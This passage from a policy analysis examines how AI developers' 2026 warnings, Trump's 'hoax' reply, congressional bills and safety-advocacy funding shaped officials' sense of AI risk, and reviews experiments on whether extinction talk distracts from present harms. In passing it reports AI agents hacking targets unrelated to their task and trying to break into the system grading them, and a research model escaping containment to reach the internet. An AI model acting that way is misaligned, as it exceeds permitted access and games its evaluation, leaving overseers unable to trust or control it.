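The more important decision, to rule out compulsory approval, came before the phone calls. In early May Hassett was talking about approval like that for medicines, but by 21 May the draft expressly ruled it out. Axios's source said that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for such wording, but there is no comparable account of a developer winning it. The commerce secretary's added role probably owes more to a dispute inside the government. Kahn notes that the Commerce Department wanted to keep its lead in testing models, while the intelligence agencies wanted responsibility for it.

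Mythos was arguably the kind of evidence that Anthropic had said in 2025 should lead to compulsory testing. Officials took it seriously enough to warn the country's largest banks, but the order they wrote in response let developers decline testing.

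## The company warnings of September 2026 and the official response

In September 2026 the heads of several competing developers told governments, within days of one another, that AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. The response suggests that alarm from developers does not reliably make officials more worried about risk. President Trump called the danger a hoax. Parts of Congress and the federal agencies took it more seriously, but AI agents were breaking into outside systems at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the executives' warnings contributed.

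### What the companies said

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years working there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote on X that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped what was at stake. At Anthropic, he wrote, staff understood the danger but believed they had to build superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly.

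Coxon added that many executives and senior researchers chose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but voiced fear in private. If he is right, developers were reducing officials' sense of urgency about AI's risks even while critics accused them of scaremongering. Coxon named nobody, though Toner had told the Senate something similar in 2024. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research (making AI do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

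Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, but that two things had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI agents hacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system grading their performance.

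Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first of these steps immediately.

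Altman and Musk supported him. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", sixteen months after telling senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) also lists Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as a supporter. On 23 September Altman made his case at a United Nations Security Council meeting on AI.

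Other executives disagreed. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the risks overblown, and Mark Zuckerberg also played down talk of runaway AI, stressing that each company was responsible for the safety of its own products. Huang had a financial interest in this view, since Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown. Officials could therefore cite industry leaders to justify calm as easily as alarm.

Outsiders could check part of Amodei's case because the evaluator METR had investigated the Hugging Face attack. His claim about the speed of progress relied more on what developers could see inside their own companies. His forecast covers March to September 2027, so nobody can judge it yet, and he gave no probability. It would have been reasonable in September 2026 to take the attack as a serious warning and still doubt his dates.

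### Trump's answer

On Monday 14 September Trump wrote in a series of posts that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes him as saying that a conspiracy against AI and data centres pleased only China, and that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He had met Altman the week before at a Republican convention in Dallas. On the day of the posts he phoned Huang, who was recording a podcast, and the two agreed on air that there was too much alarmism about AI.

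Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant to criticise their business sense, but a call for such rules would be a reason to believe their warnings, since a company that didn't fear its own product would be unlikely to ask for rules that could ruin it. A sceptic would do better to argue that the rules wouldn't ruin the companies.

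The president's other statements and actions don't fit the word "hoax" very well. In the same posts, he took credit for having stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) credits the White House with steps that September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The president would have little use for such a hotline if he thought the danger was entirely invented.

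The same administration had acted on Anthropic's warning about Mythos in April, but an official could believe both warnings equally and still find that one much easier to act on. Officials could try Mythos themselves, and alerting the banks was an easy first step. In September, seven weeks before the midterm elections, Amodei was asking them to slow an industry that had been driving much of the country's economic growth, because of what a future swarm might do. Stocks slipped that Monday morning at the prospect of a slowdown.

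### The lunch and the accord

Two weeks later, many of the same executives had lunch with Trump at the White House. In *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings*, Gold (2026) had predicted that they were "more likely to be fêted than reprimanded", despite a weekend of headlines about AI agents getting into systems without permission. In *'We can't stifle it'*, Kinnard (2026) reports that Huang sat on the president's right and Musk on his left. Amodei, Zuckerberg and the heads of Google and Microsoft also attended, along with Vice President Vance, Treasury Secretary Bessent and House Speaker Mike Johnson. OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman, because Altman was opening its developer conference in San Francisco.

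Earlier that day Trump had promised never to stifle a technology that would be "bigger than the industrial revolution". After lunch he announced that he and the executives had signed a voluntary accord. BNN Bloomberg's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes the accord as including internal and external reviews of the technology. Trump said the companies understood that they had to police themselves. He also said that the Justice Department and the FBI supplied regulation "automatically".

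The warnings may have had some effect on the accord's text. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But he had wanted governments to require them, and Trump accepted a promise instead. The administration had made the same choice in the Action Plan and the June order.

The document's formal name is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump insists on calling artificial intelligence in general "super intelligence", and by October Senator Bernie Moreno was writing to Amodei about "the public SI discourse". Coxon used the term for a future danger. Administration officials used it that day while launching a chatbot that helps people find government services, so their using it isn't evidence that they expect machines far beyond human ability. The term suits an administration with high capability urgency because it makes the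 technology sound grander but not more dangerous.

### Agency staff and the task force

By early October the White House had an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. On 9 October, ten days after Trump praised self-policing, the task force told companies they had to report incidents immediately. Anthropic's late disclosure about government websites prompted that demand, and the task force's statement did not rely on Amodei's forecast.

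Officials below the president seem to have found the companies' warnings hard to separate from the companies' interests. *The AI industry's contradictions take center stage in Washington, Silicon Valley* (Curi and Fried, 2026) describes "deep-seated skepticism" in the administration about regulation and about what the top AI companies wanted. Anthropic and OpenAI had often published bad news on Friday nights, and Curi reports that regulators couldn't decide whether the companies were trying to bury it before they sold shares or had inexperienced staff.

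Despite this scepticism, agency staff cared about risk. CAISI went on testing some of the companies' models, and the task force began working with Anthropic and others on a process for reporting incidents, though companies found the early version confusing. These officials wanted to know what a model had done to a particular system, which they could verify, and were less willing to accept a chief executive's view of the next twelve months.

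### Congress

The executives' sudden agreement did not lead to agreement in Congress. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found that the alarmed companies were themselves divided over legislation. OpenAI was the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry police itself. Speaker Johnson told CNN on 13 September that he preferred a "partnership" with the companies. Two weeks later he said that "a little oversight, a little transparency" would go a long way, but he did not commit to a bill before the new Congress. This small move towards concern came just after the weekend of headlines about rogue agents.

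The clearest case of a legislator using a company insider's warning is Senator Sanders, who cited Coxon the next day when he announced a bill to ban superintelligence. But Coxon had just quit in protest, and Sanders was already critical of the industry.

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, proposed a "kill switch" for rogue AI systems. He told Axios that he had been willing to work more closely with OpenAI until the Hugging Face attack and the company's decision to withdraw from testifying at a hearing. His concern about AI apparently grew along with his distrust of OpenAI. OpenAI's Chris Lehane responded that the company had "engaged constructively and proactively" in dozens of meetings. A senior Democratic aide called OpenAI accessible and frank, but thought the whole industry was slow and indecisive about the details of a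 law.

By late October some legislators mostly wanted the executives to stop talking. Curi's Axios report that month was headlined "Washington's message to AI execs: Please shut up". Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, said the companies were "tripping over their own shoelaces" in trying to sell the public on AI's value. Lawmakers complained that executives switched between predicting prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in a single appearance. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted his party to campaign against the industry's political money and its closeness to Trump. Curtis was judging the warnings as salesmanship and Murphy saw a political opportunity, so neither complaint shows what the senator believed about the danger.

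The midterm elections then changed the politics of AI regulation. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that calls for restrictions were growing as the balance of power in Washington was about to shift. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, while leaving stronger state laws in force.

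| Proposal | Put forward by | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Backers include one Republican | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow; most measures would start after 18 months |

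These three proposals are much stronger than anything the White House accepted, and they overlap with what Amodei had requested. Placing government evaluators inside companies resembles the first step of his September plan. But he had borrowed that idea from banking, where regulators already place supervisors alongside a bank's staff, and legislators could have done the same without him. The proposals are evidence that some members of Congress considered AI's risks urgent. Because none had become law by early December, they are poor evidence that a majority did.

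### What the companies stood to gain

Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when they issued their warnings. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, raised the suspicion that the companies wanted to win public favour and write their own safety rules before anyone else did. In the same report, Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, thought the leading companies were using safety to build "a wall or a moat" against smaller competitors, according to the version of the story in Hürriyet Daily News, *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026).

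Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that the companies might instead want a slowdown for financial reasons, because they were spending investors' money so quickly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was willing to assume that Amodei's concern was genuine, but objected that Anthropic's chief executive was proposing to set the pace of a race his company was winning. Karpf noted that Anthropic was also boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. If so, the company was promoting capability urgency to investors in the same weeks that it promoted risk urgency to officials.

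Anthropic replied to the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and Amodei's 2023 testimony supports this. The testimony is evidence against the charge that Anthropic discovered the danger just before its listing, but not against the charge that the rules it prefers would suit its own interests. OpenAI pointed to a recent pause in training its strongest models. Its spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said the public wanted assurance that companies were building AI safely, and that this began with the companies' own actions.

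OpenAI did pause, but only from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its paper *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Eleven days would not save a company much money, so the financial explanation is weak. But OpenAI was responding to a failure of its own containment, and any company worried about its liability might have done the same. OpenAI also scrapped the release of a new version of Astra, its most powerful model, over safety concerns, just before a conference at which it was promoting more than 20 other launches.

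### Amodei's November plan and the training delay

Amodei's second essay appeared on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. He proposed that federal law require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and give the government power to block releases and internal training. Developers would also have to wait, for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a model much stronger than its predecessors to improve the next one. He still rejected a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable".

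He also opposed two legal protections that a self-interested company might have sought. He would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and would still allow lawsuits over harm caused by a company that obeyed the federal rules. His position was clearer than Anthropic's had been in October. Curi reports that the company put forward a bill that month that included federal preemption of state laws, which it had broadly opposed, and that one of its senior policy officials later retreated from parts of the bill. Anthropic said it opposed preemption unless rigorous federal rules came with it.

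Companies risk little by making requests of this kind while a president who opposes regulation can veto the resulting bills, just as Altman risked little by asking for a licensing agency in 2023. Amodei had also written in September that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If he is right, his request for it is weak evidence of how frightened he is. David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg*.

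The steps Anthropic took alone are more informative. It had begun working with embedded evaluators, and it promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. It would be about half of a three-month lead.

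In a model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group considers this a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

| Measure | Median delay in the AI Futures Project's model |
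|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, adopted throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks until it automates nearly all office work |
| 60- to 90-day wait, required from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same milestones |

These estimates are medians of very wide ranges, from a group that wants AI research paused as soon as possible. They measure how much safer the delay makes the world, but Anthropic's sincerity depends on how much it gives up, which could be a lot even if the delay achieves little. If the delay sets back Anthropic's own progress by only a few days too, though, the sacrifice is much smaller than "six weeks" suggests.

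Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the essay, after falling below their offering price the week before. The rise may have had other causes. But if shareholders do reward such delays, even a company that saw no danger would have reason to announce one. Anthropic announced this delay after its listing, so it can't have been meant to raise the listing price.

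Some evidence also counts against the company's resolve. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) notes that Anthropic had removed a pledge to halt development of its models if it failed to control their risks. In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. That leaves the decision with the company's leaders, who have the most to lose by reaching that conclusion. On balance, the evaluators and the delays make it more likely that Amodei believes what he told officials, but they don't show that he has judged the size of the danger correctly.

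Some of Amodei's sharpest critics think he understated the risks. He wrote that with the right choices they could be "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Amodei asserted this more than he argued for it, and that he had to believe it to justify building the technology at all. Lifland thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China. If they are right, even an official who fully accepted Amodei's essay, which Sacks attacked as self-serving, would have felt too little urgency about the risks.

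## Experiments on whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics have complained since early 2023, as Sarah Shoker does, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. This differs from the usual charge of hype, because even an accurate warning could do damage if officials neglected other problems to respond to it. Researchers have tested part of the complaint on more than 10,000 members of the public and found little support for it, but the complaint is mostly about officials.

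### The distraction argument

The full argument has five steps:

1. Officials, journalists and voters can attend to only a few problems at a time.
2. Warnings that AI could wipe out humanity take up some of that attention.
3. People then pay less attention to harms that AI already causes or worsens, such as discrimination, surveillance, poor treatment of workers and killing in war.
4. Governments therefore regulate those harms later or more weakly than they otherwise would.
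5. This suits developers, because rules on present harms would restrict products they already sell.

If all five steps are right, company warnings inflate officials' urgency about future harm and deflate their urgency about present harm.

An early version of the argument was aimed at an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group. The letter, published in March 2023, asked AI labs to pause training of their most powerful models for six months. It cited a paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and a fourth researcher, all of whom rejected the letter. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* calls the harms of AI "real and present" and asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have,"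 Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. A pause would have hurt developers, so it's hard to see the letter as a way of protecting them, although Elon Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to the institute, founded xAI that year.

The argument applied better to developers after their chief executives signed the statement on extinction that May. In June the journal Nature published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Nature's editors complained that such talk encouraged a race between nations and let a narrow group of technology executives dominate the debate. People other than executives also signed the statement, however. Goudarzi (2023) put the number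 of signatories at more than 350 and listed the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton among them.

Hanna and Bender made the case at greater length in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They cited wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft through management software and routine discrimination in housing and health care. They accused corporate labs of using "pseudoscientific research reports" to steer regulators towards imaginary scenarios. They thought the companies' voluntary commitments of July 2023 hinted at the same scenarios. The commitments were toothless, as Hanna and Bender said, but they also gave priority to research on bias and privacy.

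Shoker's version in 2026 put more weight on war. According to ABC News, she told the Associated Press that military AI systems "are already used to kill people". She also said Silicon Valley was more comfortable with talk of unproven threats than with talk of surveillance, the environmental effects of data centres or uncontrolled hacking. Hacking fits her argument poorly, because Amodei had built his warning that month around the attack on Hugging Face. In that case, talk of a future catastrophe drew attention to a present harm.

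Talk of extinction doesn't suit every developer, either. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, used a form of the distraction argument when he said that current problems deserved full attention and that many predictions about AI were speculative. Members of Britain's House of Lords also said that fears of extinction were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Officials who know the argument may guard against being distracted.

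*AGI Hype*, an online post, applies the argument to the resources governments have for making policy. Governments can prepare for AGI or regulate existing AI, and AGI may or may not arrive. According to the post, companies gain most if governments prepare for AGI and it never comes, because ordinary products then face few rules. The post concedes that nobody can prove the companies intend this, and it leaves open how likely AGI is. But how much governments would lose by preparing for AGI depends heavily on that likelihood. One commenter replied that the mechanisms behind many present harms resemble those behind feared future harms, so good rules might help with both.

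In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) rejects the idea that companies warn of extinction as a tactic. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The survey is good evidence that people can hold these fears without a commercial motive. It doesn't show whether the warnings distract officials from present harms, because even sincere warnings can take up officials' time.

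### Safety research as a reason to postpone rules

A company can also influence regulators without mentioning extinction. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that developers' safety work helps persuade governments to settle for voluntary standards. Companies describe their tests as rigorous enough to show when a model becomes dangerous, so a voluntary promise to act on the results seems sufficient. Binding rules seem premature, though, because companies also describe the science of testing as immature. Governments, companies and universities then fund more research on testing, which makes the voluntary system more scientifically respectable.

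Yew and Judge found both claims in company documents. OpenAI and Anthropic have described their tests as a strong basis for judging what a model can do. Yet OpenAI called the science of evaluating AI risk "nascent" in 2023. In 2024, responding to California's SB 1047, Amodei called that immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Anthropic had also assured customers that its safety policy would "not alter current uses of Claude". Yew and Judge compare the process to firefighters burning a strip of land so that a larger fire can't spread.

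Their clearest example of an official body accepting such reassurance is the European Parliament's archive unit, which used Anthropic's technology. The unit stated in its documents that Constitutional AI, a method in which one AI checks another's answers against written principles, "ensures" that the AI follows those principles. No training method can guarantee that. The example shows that a company's description can mislead officials, but not that it weakened a rule, since an archive unit doesn't write safety law.

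Yew and Judge don't claim that safety techniques fail or that companies use them insincerely. The science of testing was still young in 2023 and 2024, and an adviser with no stake in the outcome might also have recommended flexible rules. Tests can also increase urgency, as they did when British government testers confirmed much of what Anthropic had said about Mythos.

### Three experiments on the public

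The best test of the distraction argument so far is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. They registered 69 hypotheses in advance, which made it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

The first experiment, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one. Hoes and Gilardi recruited everyone through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

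Participants in three of the four groups read five headlines with short introductory texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about AI's benefits. The control group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

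Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, but the question also asked how likely AI was to cause it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that people might be mixing up several judgements, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. In the third, they measured capability, likelihood and significance.

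The table shows the effects of reading the extinction headlines, in points on each scale. The adjusted P-value is roughly the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Belief | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
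| AI can cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI can cause existential harm | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI can cause existential harm | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
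| Immediate harm is likely | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate harm is likely | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. They didn't make people think AI was less capable of causing immediate harm, and in the first experiment they made people think it was more capable. In the third experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read, and rated the impact of both about equally.

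One result favours the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third experiment found a slight rise. A rough calculation from its published figures puts the plausible effect between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. A small distracting effect is still possible, but one as large as in the second experiment looks unlikely, at least among Americans.

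The article's title is therefore a little too firm. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes describes the finding well in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

Rating harms also doesn't require people to choose between them. Someone can rate both extinction and discrimination at eight out of ten, but a committee chair with one free hearing date has to pick a subject. In some experiments, Hoes and Gilardi asked participants to rank harms, support a petition or judge policies, which comes closer to a choice, but their article concentrates on the ratings. Participants read only five headlines in one sitting, and months of news coverage might have a different effect.

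### Messages and news coverage

Extinction may attract less public attention than other AI risks. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group. The researchers work for organisations interested in mobilising the public, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages succeed. But they only compared the appeal of different messages, and didn't test whether hearing about extinction made people care less about jobs.

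News coverage doesn't seem to have neglected present harms either. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared coverage in six countries and found that socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common category. In the United States, left-leaning outlets emphasised those risks, while right-leaning ones wrote most about misuse by malicious actors. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found that three leading American newspapers stressed everyday uses and current effects more than speculation about the future. Their tone was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were those who developed or sold it.

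A subject's share of coverage can't show whether another subject displaced it. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a month about AI's harms, all about present ones. A year later they publish 300, including 60 about extinction. The share about present harms has fallen from 100 to 80 percent, but the number of articles about them has risen from 100 to 240. Extinction warnings might have caused some of that increase by making editors more interested in AI generally.

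### Officials' time, budgets and bills

None of these studies measured what officials did. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the idea that talk of extinction distracts individuals from present harms, but leave open how institutions set agendas, spend money and direct regulators' attention. For example, an official could remain just as worried about biased software but have no staff left to work on it.

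In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked for signs in politics and business that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They thought the evidence was weak. Investment in generative AI had grown almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT's success explained this more simply than fear of extinction did. Funding for AI ethics organisations had continued, and search interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown. They conceded that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so a regulator with a fixed budget might have to choose between the two. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, so the team had some stake in the question.

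Their best political example is California in 2024, when Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophic risk. The federal record is similar. Biden's executive order covered both kinds of harm. Congress passed the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law against publishing intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent, but no comprehensive law on frontier models. Of the nine AI forums that Schumer held in the Senate in 2023, one was about "doomsday scenarios", while others covered workers, elections, privacy and copyright. The Bletchley summit leaned the other way: three of its four roundtables on risk covered misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control.

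These counts contradict the strongest form of the argument, that talk of extinction leaves no attention for any other harm. They can't show how many more laws on discrimination or surveillance governments would have passed without the warnings. A law against deepfake pornography is also relatively easy to agree on and hardly restricts what developers sell, so lawmakers may have done much less about the harms described by Shoker and by Hanna and Bender than the totals suggest.

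The change of administration offers another rough check. If warnings of extinction had been drawing officials' attention away from discrimination, attention to discrimination should have increased once those warnings faded from American government statements in 2025. The Action Plan showed that it decreased. This doesn't refute the argument, because the election changed officials' views on both subjects at once, but it suggests that party politics had a much larger effect than any competition for attention.

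In a proper test, researchers would brief randomly chosen legislative offices on extinction and brief others for the same length of time on an unrelated subject. Over the following year, they would record which meetings the offices accepted, what their members asked at hearings and which bills they sponsored. They would also have to track bills on subjects other than AI, because members might make time for extinction by taking it from tax policy rather than from discrimination by AI.

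Congress is probably too small for an experiment on whether warnings of extinction distract legislators from AI's present harms. If 30 percent of offices would normally sponsor a bill on those harms, and a briefing on extinction cut that to 20 percent, researchers would need about 590 offices to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. Congress has only 535 voting members, and many of them talk to each other about what they hear. State legislatures have more than 7,000 members in total. The political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff have already run an experiment on that scale, in which they emailed state legislators about AI policy and recorded who engaged with the material. Stories engaged legislators about as well as expert information did, but the experiment didn't compare warnings of extinction with accounts of present harm.

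## Safety-advocacy groups, their funders and voters as other sources of urgency

Like developers, charities, think tanks and campaign groups told officials that AI might be dangerous, some of them by helping to put staff into government. By 2025 many voters were also uneasy. If advocates frightened an official too much, the official may be wrong about AI without any developer being responsible. David Sacks blames the advocates, and his case is fair for some Biden-era policies but weak for public opinion. The advocates and Anthropic are so closely connected that it is often impossible to say which of them an official was listening to.

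### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy is a grant-maker funded mostly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical skills and finds them policy posts for a year or two.

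*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises Politico's findings about fellows in Senate offices. Chuck Schumer's three main partners on AI legislation, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Many of Politico's sources called the arrangement a conflict of interest, and critics feared it would steer Congress towards distant risks and away from rules that would restrict companies immediately.

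Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions and that its fellows' work is "entirely driven by their host organization". The newspaper's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that nine fellows were in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and that some fellows have published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI. It also reports that Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million and that Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, gave $11.8 million in 2023.

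The senators' later actions don't fit the critics' fear very well. Schumer's forums were mostly about nearer-term problems. The roadmap that he, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published in May 2024 was best known for recommending $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI research, which is a sign of capability urgency.

Fellows' work on chip exports was closer to the policies that their funder's circle favours. One fellow supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Another was hosted by Senator Jim Banks, who in August 2025 introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Offices choose whether to take a fellow, so Banks may have wanted one because he already cared about the subject.

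### RAND and Biden's executive order

Politico's second report, in December 2023, was about Jason Matheny's research institute, RAND. In a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Senator Ted Cruz repeated its main finding, that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for Executive Order 14110. They had worked especially on section 4, which contained the reporting duty for developers. Cruz, who wanted to discredit the order, added that it included all six recommendations a RAND official had given Congress in September 2023, but this overlap is much weaker evidence of RAND's influence than the drafts.

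RAND has described its role more modestly. According to Cruz, a spokesperson said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes RAND's general defence that it does research and then shares it. Fox News reported another spokesperson's statement that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. Yet the Washington Examiner reports that he told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" both new export controls and an executive action due the following week. These accounts can all be true if Matheny's staff did the work without him.

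Open Philanthropy gave RAND about $16 million in 2023. According to its own grant record, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, it gave $10.5 million of this in October for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, so that grant is very unlikely to have paid for RAND's work on drafting it, though the other $5.5 million might have.

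RAND's role in drafting the reporting requirement is the best-documented case of a safety funder's grantee shaping federal policy on AI risk. But it doesn't show that RAND made officials feel more urgency, and Biden's alarm had other recorded sources, including ChatGPT and a cloned voice. A White House that had already decided to act quickly would need people who could draft such a requirement, and RAND had them.

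### The open letters

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit advocacy group, wrote the one-sentence statement on extinction published in May 2023. In Techdirt's *2023*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt writes that Open Philanthropy supplied more than 90 percent of the centre's funds. That October, Rishi Sunak presented the statement as a warning from the biggest developers, whose chief executives had signed it. The executives might never have made the statement together without the centre, though a prime minister would probably have ignored it if they hadn't signed.

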